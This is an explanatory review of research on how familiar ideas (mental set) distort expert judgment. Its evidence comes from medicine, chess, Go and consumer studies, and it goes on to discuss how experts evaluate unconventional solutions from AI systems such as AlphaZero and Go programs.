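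Wrong suggestions had a more harmful effect in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012). Thirty-eight hospital doctors training in internal medicine read eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds per case to say whether they agreed. Half the suggestions were correct. The doctors accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The article gives the figure for wrong suggestions as 52%, but the average scores it reports imply about 41%.

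This tested how the doctors judged suggested diagnoses. On either figure, they could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting suggestions. Because the suggestions were ordinary diagnoses, the result doesn't show how the doctors would have judged an unusual one.

A pilot study, which serves much the same purpose as the one-solution problem in chess, gave fifteen similar doctors the same cases without suggestions. They found the correct diagnosis 82% of the time on the cases that came with wrong suggestions in the main experiment. Doctors in the main experiment rejected those suggestions only about 59% of the time, going by the average scores, so most of them probably knew enough to do better.

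The two experiments also differed in that the interns had to name their own diagnosis, while the more senior doctors only had to agree or disagree with one they were given. Agreeing may make it easier to skip looking for an alternative. If so, that would be a reason to ask a judge for her own answer before showing her someone else's, although neither study tested that.

However, in a trial with 297 family doctors, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) found in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that doctors were more accurate if they received diagnoses to consider before they began testing their own ideas. A list of possibilities may widen a doctor's search instead of narrowing it as a single suggestion would.

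### The second abnormality and the gorilla

Radiologists who find one abnormality on an image sometimes miss another, which is called satisfaction of search. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues demonstrated it in 1990 by adding an artificial nodule (a small round spot) to chest X-rays that already showed an abnormality. Radiologists were less accurate at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule was present.

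In 2015 Berbaum and colleagues repeated the test with digital images and 20 radiologists. When an image had an added nodule, the radiologists were more reluctant to report another abnormality, but they were just as able to distinguish images with one from those without. They also spent about as long on the images with an added nodule. These results did not support the explanation implied by the effect's name, that radiologists stop looking once they have found something.

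Satisfaction of search resembles the chess result because in both cases finding one thing keeps an expert from reporting another. But the smothered mate is an alternative to the other solution, while a patient can have both abnormalities at once.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in chest scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

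All 25 untrained people who did the same task also missed the gorilla, so this result doesn't prove that expertise blinds people, though it is often cited that way. It isn't an Einstellung effect either, since no familiar solution was involved. The radiologists were concentrating on small, pale spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the chess studies. If people can look at something without noticing it, making chess players look at the right squares might not be enough for them to notice the better move.

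### Bias or missing knowledge?

In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues challenge the emphasis on bias. They accept that experimenters can produce biases in doctors, but argue that nobody has established how much these biases contribute to errors in practice. They give more weight to gaps in knowledge, partly because errors become less common as doctors gain expertise. They point out that teaching doctors to recognise biases has not reduced errors.

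This seems to contradict Graber and colleagues, who found faulty knowledge in few of their cases. But a medical record shows what a doctor did more clearly than what she knew. If she doesn't know that an arthritis drug can make a patient more vulnerable to tuberculosis, she has no reason to keep looking once heart failure seems to fit. A reviewer may then classify the gap in her knowledge as premature closure. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, whose data included the doctors' own reflections, also found premature closure among the most common errors. It cites research suggesting that a lack of diagnostic skill, such as difficulty interpreting images, may underlie it.

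Premature closure describes what went wrong but doesn't explain why. Experiments can help explain it by showing how doctors handle the same case without the misleading idea. In one of Staal and colleagues' cases, a patient had abdominal pain from a twisted ovary. Only 2 of 12 interns found the diagnosis without a suggestion, and 2 of 15 found it when a letter wrongly suggested appendicitis. Most interns missed the diagnosis even without the wrong suggestion, so it can hardly have been the main problem. When the letter suggested the right diagnosis, 6 of 12 gave it. The interns may have known about the condition but not thought of it without a prompt, or they may have trusted the letter.

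The pilot study by van den Berge and colleagues supports the other explanation, because similar doctors usually found the right diagnosis when nobody suggested a wrong one. Both explanations therefore seem right for some cases, and no study described here shows which is more common in ordinary practice.

The choice of remedy also depends on why the doctor missed the illness. A checklist may help a doctor who knows about the illness but has not thought of it, but is less useful to one who would not recognise it even after reading its name.

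### Does experience protect doctors?

In the 2012 experiment on distorted evidence, doctors with more than ten years in practice distorted new facts less than their less experienced colleagues (by an average of 1.04 points, compared with 1.78). Their weaker initial beliefs may partly explain this. The difference fits the chess finding that stronger players miss fewer good moves, though years in practice are only a rough guide to skill.

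Staal and colleagues suggest the opposite for referral letters, that their interns resisted wrong suggestions because they had seen too few patients to rely on recognition and had to reason more deliberately. The study can't show whether they are right, because it included no experienced doctors for comparison and the interns found the cases hard even without suggestions.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to judge whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, an abnormal type that can be a sign of leukaemia. At first, half of the cells were blast cells, and later only a fifth were. When participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast cell once blast cells were rarer, though the professionals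 shifted less. Without this feedback, both groups shifted little or not at all.

The task involved no familiar first idea, so it provides little evidence about premature closure. It does show that feedback does not always improve judgment. Novices who received feedback in the first half of the experiment changed their criterion but became no better at telling the cells apart. Specialists who learn from experience that unusual answers are rarely right could likewise become less willing to accept any of them, including the correct ones.

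## Experts shown a better solution they did not find

A mental set sometimes loses its effect when people are shown a better solution, perhaps because they don't have to think of it themselves.

Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 chess experts (average rating 2231) the problems from their first two experiments, along with both the familiar and the better solutions. The experts then estimated what percentage of players at each level would find the better one.

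| Players | Short mate, predicted | Short mate, actual | Four other problems, predicted | Four other problems, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (with Grandmasters in the four other problems) | 86% | 50% | 97% | 92% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 89% | 69% |
| Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% | 73% | 35% |

The experts ranked the groups correctly but thought the short mate far easier to find than it was. One told the researchers, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this", and said that no Master would miss the mate. Nine of the 11 Masters had missed it. The researchers' statistical model implies that a player rated 2231 had about a 3% chance of finding it, so most of the 12 experts would probably have missed it too.

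The experts in the survey saw only correct solutions and had to predict what other players would do, so the survey did not test whether they could tell good solutions from bad ones. But they seem to have accepted the mate, since someone who doubted it would probably not have expected most players to find it.

The mate is also easy to verify. After White's first move, the black king can go to two squares. On one it is checkmated immediately, and on the other Black can't stop checkmate two moves later. A strong player can probably confirm this in seconds, even if she would never have found the mate herself.

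Bilalić and colleagues concede that the shorter mate is not obviously better than the smothered mate, because both force a win. They therefore asked players to find the shortest win. Without such an instruction, a judge could agree that an unfamiliar solution works and still see no reason to prefer it.

The wrong predictions also suggest that experts who see a solution can't easily tell whether they would have found it themselves. They may then give too little credit to whoever found it, or assume that their colleagues already know it.

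### A plan that had just been ruled out

Bilalić and colleagues' third experiment shows that having the right idea is not always enough. The participants were 12 specialists in one line of play: five Grandmasters, four Masters and three Candidate Masters. They saw three similar positions, one after another, and had up to ten minutes to find Black's best move in each.

In the first position, Black's best plan was to push a pawn on the king's side, giving it up for a while but letting Black's pieces control important squares. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square and the plan no longer worked, because White could keep the extra pawn. Both positions were familiar to specialists, and all 12 players solved them.

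In the third position, the bishop was still on the square that had ruled out the plan. But one of White's knights was now too far away to help defend, so the plan was right again. Four of the five Grandmasters chose it, and the other eight players did not.

Most of the players mentioned the plan aloud but rejected it because they wrongly thought it would turn out badly. The bishop usually does make the plan unworkable, and they didn't see that this position was an exception.

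The strongest players also doubted the plan at first. They returned to it because they were dissatisfied with their other options, and only then noticed what the knight's new position had changed. A specialist judging someone else's proposal may have no such reason to look again, especially if she already has a solution she likes.

The experiment does not show how much the earlier positions contributed to the mistake, because Bilalić and colleagues had no comparison group that saw only the third position. They describe that position as very difficult, so some of the Masters might have misjudged the plan anyway. They also attribute part of the Grandmasters' success to greater skill at assessing positions.

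The players also had to come up with the plan themselves. If another player had suggested it, they might have examined it more carefully, assuming she had a reason, or they might have pointed to the bishop and dismissed the idea.

Bilalić and colleagues see a parallel in Lewandowsky and Kirsner's bushfire study, although the parallel is with only one person, a senior expert who solved a problem that confused all the others.

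### Experts and new products

Consumer researchers have run a different kind of test, in which people assess something new that somebody else has invented. In *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products*, Moreau, Lehmann and Markman (2001) report two such experiments. They distinguish continuous innovations, which fit what people already know about a product, from discontinuous ones, which don't. The digital camera was a discontinuous innovation when most people used film.

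The researchers measured how well people said they understood a product, what net benefits they saw in it, and how much they liked it. Experts reported understanding continuous innovations better than novices did and saw more benefit in them, so experts liked these products more. The pattern reversed for discontinuous innovations, and people who knew a lot about film photography responded less favourably to digital cameras than novices did.

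This pattern is what we would expect if expertise helps people judge conventional solutions and hinders them with unconventional ones. But a preference is not a correct or incorrect answer. An experienced photographer who was unimpressed by an early digital camera may have been right about its picture quality at the time. To show that experts judged badly, researchers would need products whose merits they could establish independently.

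Experts may also have had more to lose from a change. Gourville (2006), in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers*, argues that much of the resistance to new products comes from people overvaluing what they already own. A keen photographer might own several film cameras and lenses. Overvaluing them could explain why she dislikes a digital camera, but it explains less easily why she would find it harder to understand.

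Caution about new products can be sensible, too. Gourville cites a study in which 47% of companies that pioneered a new product category later left it. If unconventional products often fail, an expert who demands strong evidence before accepting one may make fewer mistakes than a novice who likes whatever is new.

### How a familiar idea could distort a verdict

A mental set could lead someone judging a solution to look only at familiar features, assess the solution by its resemblance to ones she knows, stop checking too early, or mistake it for a familiar error. The evidence for these possibilities varies in strength, and much of it comes from people who were not experts.

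Chess players searching for the shorter mate kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one. Someone who is shown the shorter mate has less trouble looking at the right squares, because she can follow the moves. She could still miss a detail that nobody points out. In the third chess experiment, the plan began with a pawn move on one side of the board but depended on a knight on the other. A judge who saw only the pawn move might not think to look at the knight.

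Feil and Mestre found a related pattern in memory for physics diagrams. Physics experts were more likely to remember features that mattered to the physics, but in some cases people who had never taken college physics remembered features that the experts did not. This selective memory usually helps experts because it saves them from remembering useless details. It would hurt them if an unusual solution depended on a detail that seldom matters. The experiment tested only memory, so it does not show that experts misjudge such solutions.

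FactorDaily's *How is your DSLR-toting FB friend different from a professional photographer* describes experiments in which people chose between MP3 players, mobile phones or laptops. Experts gave more weight than novices to features with no counterpart in the competing product. An expert may know what an extra feature is worth, while a novice finds it easier to compare features that both products have. But these were all familiar kinds of product, and experts may be worse at assessing one that works in an unfamiliar way.

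The best evidence for judging by resemblance comes from students. In *What Is It?*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) showed 128 undergraduates two advertisements for a digital camera called the DX-250. One compared it to a film camera and the other to a computer scanner, but both had the same picture and main text. The students had 45 seconds to think about each advertisement. In an earlier check, none of 40 people had ever used or seen a digital camera.

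The researchers asked the students where in an electronics store they would look for the DX-250. Among students who answered after one advertisement, 74% chose the camera department if they had seen the camera advertisement, compared with 32% if they had seen the scanner one. The order still mattered among students who answered after seeing both. Of these, 59% chose the camera department if the camera advertisement came first, and 35% if it came second.

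The students also picked which of three photographs, differing only in sharpness, best matched the quality they expected. Those who had classed the product as a camera expected sharper pictures than those who had classed it as a computer accessory. Students who expected sharper pictures liked the product more.

The first comparison therefore influenced how the students classed the product, and how they classed it correlated with how good they expected it to be. This correlation is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not control how each student classed the product. The students also were not experts with a habit to overcome. An expert would presumably make the first comparison herself, by likening an unfamiliar solution to one from her own field.

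People may also treat unfamiliarity itself as a bad sign. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Mueller and colleagues in which people who said they valued creativity still associated new ideas with impracticality and uncertainty. Such an association would make a judge stricter about accepting new solutions without necessarily making her worse at telling good ones from bad ones.

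The evidence is stronger that knowledge can make people stop too early. In three studies, *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) found that people who already knew more about a type of product learned less about a new one. They could have learned more than the others, but they were less motivated and paid too little attention when they first read the information.

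In two of the studies, the researchers controlled how much the participants knew beforehand. This makes it more likely that the knowledge itself caused the inattention, rather than some trait of people who become knowledgeable. The participants were consumers and may have had little reason to read carefully. Specialists whose job is to assess solutions should have more reason to, although the accountants who misapplied the new tax rule may have made a similar mistake.

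An explanation of why a solution is wrong can also lead people to check the solution less carefully. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which evaluators screened innovation proposals using recommendations from an AI system. When the system added written reasons, evaluators were more likely to follow its recommendations, especially those to reject, but no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They also examined the proposals themselves less closely, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases.

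That experiment did not involve a mental set, because the reasons came from the AI system, not the evaluators' own experience. But an expert who immediately thinks of a reason to reject a proposal may likewise feel she has already checked it.

This could also be what happened in the third chess experiment, which is the best evidence that experts mistake a good solution for a familiar error. The bishop gave the players a reason to reject the plan, and that reason had been correct in the position they had just solved. The doctors in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study made a related mistake when they undervalued the evidence for a rival diagnosis, but that diagnosis was an ordinary illness they had no standard reason to rule out.

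A learning experiment suggests why such exceptions might be hard to learn. *Old dogs* (2008) describes research by Cunha, Janiszewski and Laran, who found that once people had learned that a cue predicted one outcome, they were less likely to learn that it predicted another. In their pilot study, people tasted cheeses with differently coloured rinds. A chess specialist who has learned that the bishop means the plan will fail may likewise be slow to learn when the plan won't fail. The comparison is loose, because the specialist has to learn an exception to a rule, while the tasters had to learn that the same cue predicted another outcome.

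### The cost of checking

The results fit together better if one considers how much work it takes to check a solution.

| What people judged | How they could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short mate in chess | Play through a few moves | Experts seem to have accepted it |
| Short path through a maze | Look at the maze | Students agreed that it was better |
| Level water in a tilted glass | Tilt a glass of water | Some people believed it only after a demonstration |
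| Pawn plan in chess | Look many moves ahead and assess the resulting position | Most players considered it and rejected it |
| Digital camera | Use it for some time, or predict how useful it will be | Experts on film cameras liked it less than novices did |

The two chess cases show the difference most clearly. The short mate takes three moves and ends the game, so a player doesn't have to evaluate the final position. The pawn plan, as Bilalić and colleagues outline it, takes seven moves and only gains Black control of some important squares. To accept it, a player has to calculate correctly and then judge that those squares are worth having. Both steps give a familiar objection more chance to influence her.

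People who misperceive what is horizontal can also misjudge a correct drawing of the water in a tilted glass, so seeing the answer does not mean they can check it. Tilting a real glass tests the answer without relying on their ability to picture the water.

These comparisons can't prove that the effort of checking explains the different results. The participants, problems and measures differed, and the pawn plan was also harder to assess for reasons unrelated to mental set. A better experiment would vary the effort needed to check the solutions while keeping the solutions the same.

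Researchers could ask chess players to solve a set of problems, then show them proposed solutions to the ones they missed, some correct and some containing a mistake. Half the players would judge the proposals by looking at the board, while the rest could try them out against a chess program. If the players with the program accepted more of the correct proposals but no more of the incorrect ones, easy checking would have improved their judgment.

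This design would also compare finding and judging in the same people. The third chess experiment does so only in part, because it shows that many players who thought of the right plan misjudged it, but not how they would have judged it if someone else had proposed it.

Mathematical proofs and engineering designs would suit similar experiments because they vary widely in how hard they are to check. A mathematician may be able to follow every line of a short proof that she could never have discovered, while a long proof can take months to check. An engineer reviewing a bridge design can recalculate the load on each beam, but she can only predict how an untried material will age.

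An easy check helps only if the judge does it. Wood and Lynch's participants could have learned more about the new product by paying attention to information they already had. De Freitas and colleagues cite research by Criscuolo and colleagues, who found that evaluators were less likely to favour highly novel ideas when they had a lot to assess.

First impressions probably do the most harm when a solution takes a long time to check. If testing a strange-looking solution would take a week, a specialist has to decide whether it deserves the effort, and she has little except her experience of familiar solutions to guide her. Her first impression will hardly matter if the test takes ten seconds, because she may as well run it.

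## Grandmasters, Go professionals and machine solutions

The best chess and Go programs now play far better than any human, so researchers can show experts solutions that are unfamiliar and almost certainly correct. One measurable question about the experts' judgment is whether they are worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions are unconventional.

### An invented example

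Suppose a group of experts judges conventional and unconventional solutions, and half of each kind are correct.

| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 10% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Criterion | 0 | 0.7 |

The experts accept 60% of the correct unconventional solutions and reject 95% of the incorrect ones, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. If only 5% of all the solutions are unconventional, the experts' overall accuracy is still 89.4%. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that the experts were rejecting four in ten of the correct unconventional solutions. Looking more closely at the data might not help either, because a test of 200 solutions would include only ten unconventional ones, five of them correct.

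The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which puts numbers on sensitivity and criterion. It converts each acceptance rate into a z-score, a position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 90% becomes 1.28, 60% becomes 0.25, 10% becomes −1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. Sensitivity is the z-score for correct solutions minus the z-score for incorrect ones. The criterion is the sum of the two z-scores, halved and with its sign reversed, so a positive number means that the judge is strict. (This assumes that judges' impressions of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width.)

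In the example, the experts became both stricter and less sensitive. If they had only become stricter, they would still have accepted 82% of the correct solutions when accepting 5% of the incorrect ones, but they accepted 60%. Asking them to be less strict would therefore raise their accuracy on unconventional solutions from 77.5% to about 83% at most.

Accuracy depends on the mix of solutions as well as on the judges, so being strict can be reasonable. If only one in ten of the unconventional solutions were correct, the same experts with the same acceptance rates would be right 91.5% of the time.

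### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract from AlphaZero ideas that human players lack and to teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers started with positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rated lower.

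The artificial neurons in AlphaZero's network produce a long list of numbers for each position. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights on those numbers that scored every position in the preferred continuation at least as high as its counterpart in a worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each set would capture one idea. They called each set a concept.

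Most of these concepts were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions that used a concept, and tested whether it could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only those they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27% of the rest. The remaining concepts are more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but some players may still know them.

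Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. The test had three phases, each with four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

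| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, new puzzles | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these changes imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

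The study also had no comparison group. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, but there were so few that the second set could easily have been less difficult. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, without learning the particular concepts. They think this is less likely with players who constantly search for hidden ideas.

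The researchers ran the necessary comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They could have run a similar comparison with the grandmasters by having some of them study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the second set of puzzles. If those grandmasters had improved as much as the ones who studied examples of the concepts, the concepts themselves would have made no difference.

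The grandmasters liked the ideas they saw, calling them "clever" and "very nice" but also "not natural". One remarked that a solution was hard to spot even after seeing it. These comments suggest that top experts can appreciate a machine's unconventional solution once they see it, as the chess experts who were shown the short mate apparently did.

But the study measured learning, and its scores show only how often the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move themselves. They never had to decide whether a solution was right, and none of the solutions they studied were wrong. A player who praised everything AlphaZero suggested would have made the same comments.

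### Missing the idea or misjudging it

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's shelter. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

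*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, uses this position to question whether the grandmasters lacked a concept. Strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move later. On this view, AlphaZero did better because it calculates better.

This happened with the pawn plan in Bilalić and colleagues' study, where most of the specialists mentioned the right plan and then rejected it. But poor calculation alone doesn't explain why the grandmasters improved, because the solutions they studied didn't contain the calculations for the new puzzles. They may have become less ready to dismiss moves that looked wrong. Such a change in their criterion for judging their own ideas would fit both the blog post's objection and the higher scores.

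The grandmasters wrote summaries of their thinking at each stage, which could help settle the question, but the article does not report how often they had considered and rejected AlphaZero's move.

### Go professionals after 2016

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to control territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, now famous, surprised both Lee and the commentators.

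Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined how professionals played Go before and after AlphaGo's victory. They analysed 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the best move. The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after that victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

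Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence new to their records. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves were only 0.09 points worse.

New moves were worse on average before 2016, so a professional had some reason to distrust them then, but much less reason a few years later by the same measure. A new move in this sense is not necessarily strange, however, since every game eventually departs from earlier games.

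Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves played just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations. Professionals can't use programs during matches, so they had evidently learned to find better moves themselves. The study has no comparison group of professionals who never encountered the programs, but the timing makes another cause unlikely.

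The study is less informative about how well players judge solutions. A modern Go program shows the chance of winning after each candidate move, along with the likely replies, so players could check an unfamiliar idea in seconds. In an interview quoted in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that players used to discuss which moves had been mistakes, but that the programs had made this almost meaningless. The professionals accepted unfamiliar moves that a program stronger than they were had rated highly, which doesn't show how well they could have told good moves from bad ones without it.

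The quality of Go professionals' opening moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have discovered better openings and abandoned them because they did not see their value. This explanation is speculative and the change was small, but it illustrates how experts without good feedback could give up a better solution after finding it.

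### Did younger players adapt more?

Choi and colleagues studied about 25,000 professional Go games played from 2015 to 2019, looking mainly at the first 30 moves. They compared games from before and after February 2017, when a strong program called Leela became publicly available. Before then, a professional's average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%.

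Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. The two age groups had not been diverging before Leela's release. The younger players also shifted further towards the program's first choice.

This could mean that older players were more rigid in their thinking, but younger professionals may have studied more with the programs. The researchers had no data on how much each person used them. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where professionals adopted the programs more slowly. That difference more likely reflects exposure to the programs than greater rigidity among Japanese players, and the age difference could have the same cause.

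The top tenth of players improved by up to 45%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49%. One might expect a larger gap if the best players were the most attached to established ideas.

Choi and colleagues review studies of other occupations, and the results are mixed. In one, younger medical coders, who assign standard codes to patients' records, gained more from a program's suggestions than older ones. In another, senior workers benefited more because they knew more about the subject. In a third, people with moderate experience made the best use of an algorithm.

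### Specialists weighing AI advice

In the Go studies, professionals learned from programs and then played alone. Other researchers give people a program's advice on a particular case and see whether they change their minds. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such studies. In one, by Jussupow and colleagues, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while incorrect advice misled the novices more easily. In another, by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using the AI system's findings because reconciling them with their own was so demanding.

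Experienced radiologists and novices could differ only in criterion, meaning that the experienced ones are harder to persuade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced radiologists accept 70% of correct advice and 10% of incorrect advice, while novices accept 90% and 30%. If half the advice is correct, both groups judge it correctly 80% of the time and have identical sensitivity.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system sometimes withholds advice. They recruited 455 participants online to make eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest or which debt to repay. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the system's advice and could then change their answer. The system advised one group every time but withheld advice from the other group on two of the middle decisions. The second group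 knew in advance that the system would be selective.

In the last two decisions, the system always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38% of responses followed this advice if the system had always given advice, compared with 53% if it had sometimes given none. Among everyone else, the figures were 73% and 68%. The confident participants who always received advice became less willing to take it over time, even though it was always sound.

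The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort, because the confident participants found the task less demanding when the system sometimes stayed silent. In their analysis, however, lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

These people were not financial specialists. Their self-rated skill predicted how they responded to the missing advice, but the accuracy of their first answers did not when the researchers used it instead. This fits the idea that feeling like an expert can make people less open to other views, regardless of how much they know.

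The experiment also can't measure sensitivity, because none of the advice was wrong. A person who accepted every recommendation would have looked like a perfect judge. Some refusals weren't mistakes, since a participant who had already chosen one good option gained nothing by switching to the other.

### Discounting advice and misjudging solutions

People who ignore AI advice may have no particular trouble with unconventional solutions. If an AI system flags an ordinary tumour on a scan and a radiologist disagrees, she is rejecting a conventional suggestion. She may do so because it comes from a machine, because she is responsible for the patient, or because she has already made up her mind, and she might be just as sceptical of a colleague.

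An expert could also trust AI systems in general and still misjudge their unconventional solutions. She might readily accept ordinary suggestions but reject an odd one because it resembles a mistake her students often make. Researchers who measured only her average willingness to take advice would find it normal and miss this weakness.

To tell whether experts reject a machine's solution because of its source or because it is unconventional, researchers have to vary the solution and its supposed source separately. If experts reject both conventional and unconventional suggestions more often when they believe a machine made them, they are discounting the source. If they judge unconventional suggestions less accurately than conventional ones even without knowing the source, the unfamiliarity of the solutions is causing the errors.

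### The experiment that is missing

No study described here had experts judge both correct and incorrect solutions, with conventional and unconventional examples of each. The doctors in Van den Berge and colleagues' study saw only ordinary diagnoses, the digital camera study had no right answers, and Schut and colleagues showed only correct solutions.

In a closely related study, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) showed three well-known chess experts a booklet of puzzles composed by an AI system and asked them to pick their favourites and explain why. The experts were judging creativity and beauty, so their choices do not show whether they could tell a sound solution from a flawed one.

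Chess would suit the missing experiment because strong programs can establish which solutions are correct. Researchers could ask a separate panel of experts to solve each position and call a solution unconventional if hardly anyone proposed it. For each correct solution, they could also create a second position by moving one piece so that the same idea fails. Without these incorrect versions, judges might do well just by learning that the most unconventional moves are correct.

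Unconventional solutions may also be harder to check for reasons unrelated to habit. Researchers could control for this by testing specialists in different openings, because a plan that is routine in one opening may be almost unknown in another. They could find similar positions from two openings and show all of them to specialists in each. Each plan would then be conventional for one group and unconventional for the other. If both groups judged the unfamiliar plans worse, a difference in difficulty between the plans could not explain the result.

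The judges would need to see as many unconventional solutions as conventional ones, know that half of each kind were correct, and not know who had proposed them. A second round could label some solutions as a machine's and others as a grandmaster's, to measure the effect of the source. The experiment would have to be large, because if a judge accepted 60% of 50 correct unconventional solutions, her true rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower.

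Including players of different strengths would show whether skill protects judges against rigidity. Stronger players will probably be more accurate on both kinds of solution, so the researchers should compare how much each group's sensitivity drops from conventional to unconventional solutions. They could also test whether a player's accuracy on conventional solutions predicts her accuracy on unconventional ones. If it doesn't, a developer could not choose good judges of unfamiliar machine answers by testing candidates on familiar ones.

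## What loosens fixation, and by how much

If developers can't easily find judges who are free of mental set, they could try to make their existing judges less prone to it. Researchers have tested remedies such as warnings, breaks and new ways of describing a problem, mostly on people looking for a solution rather than judging one.

### Warnings

Luchins warned some of his volunteers "don't be blind", which reduced the effect by about 55%, as Neroni and Crilly (2020) report in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*. Later warnings had mixed results. When Chrysikou and Weisberg told people to avoid the bad features of an example, the example no longer limited them. Jansson and Smith gave designers a similar instruction, and it made no difference. Smith and colleagues told people that such examples restrict creativity, but people still copied the examples.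 A warning also failed to help the baseball fans in Wiley's study.

Neroni and Crilly suspected that people accept that fixation is common but don't think they are prone to it themselves. Sagarin and colleagues had found something similar in a study of deceptive advertising. People who saw evidence that an advert had fooled them became better at resisting later ones, but people who only considered that it might have fooled them did not.

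To test this idea, Neroni and Crilly randomly assigned students recruited online to three groups. The first group solved five jar problems with the long method and then a problem that also had a shorter solution, with instructions to find the simplest answer. All but three missed the shortcut. The researchers then showed them what they had missed and explained fixation. The second group read about fixation and the jar experiment, and had to pass a short quiz. The control group only practised the arithmetic.

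Everyone then traced words through grids of letters, looking for the shortest path. Six grids allowed only a long path, the seventh also allowed a short one, and the eighth allowed only the short one.

| | Shown their own fixation | Warned about fixation in general | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Kept to the long path when a short one was available | 72% | 94% | 92% |
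| Solved the grid with only a short path | 33% | 26% | 18% |

The general warning made no detectable difference. Seeing their own mistake helped some people, but nearly three-quarters of that group still kept to the long path. On the last grid, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Most people in every group failed it, so the short path must have been hard to find even without a competing solution.

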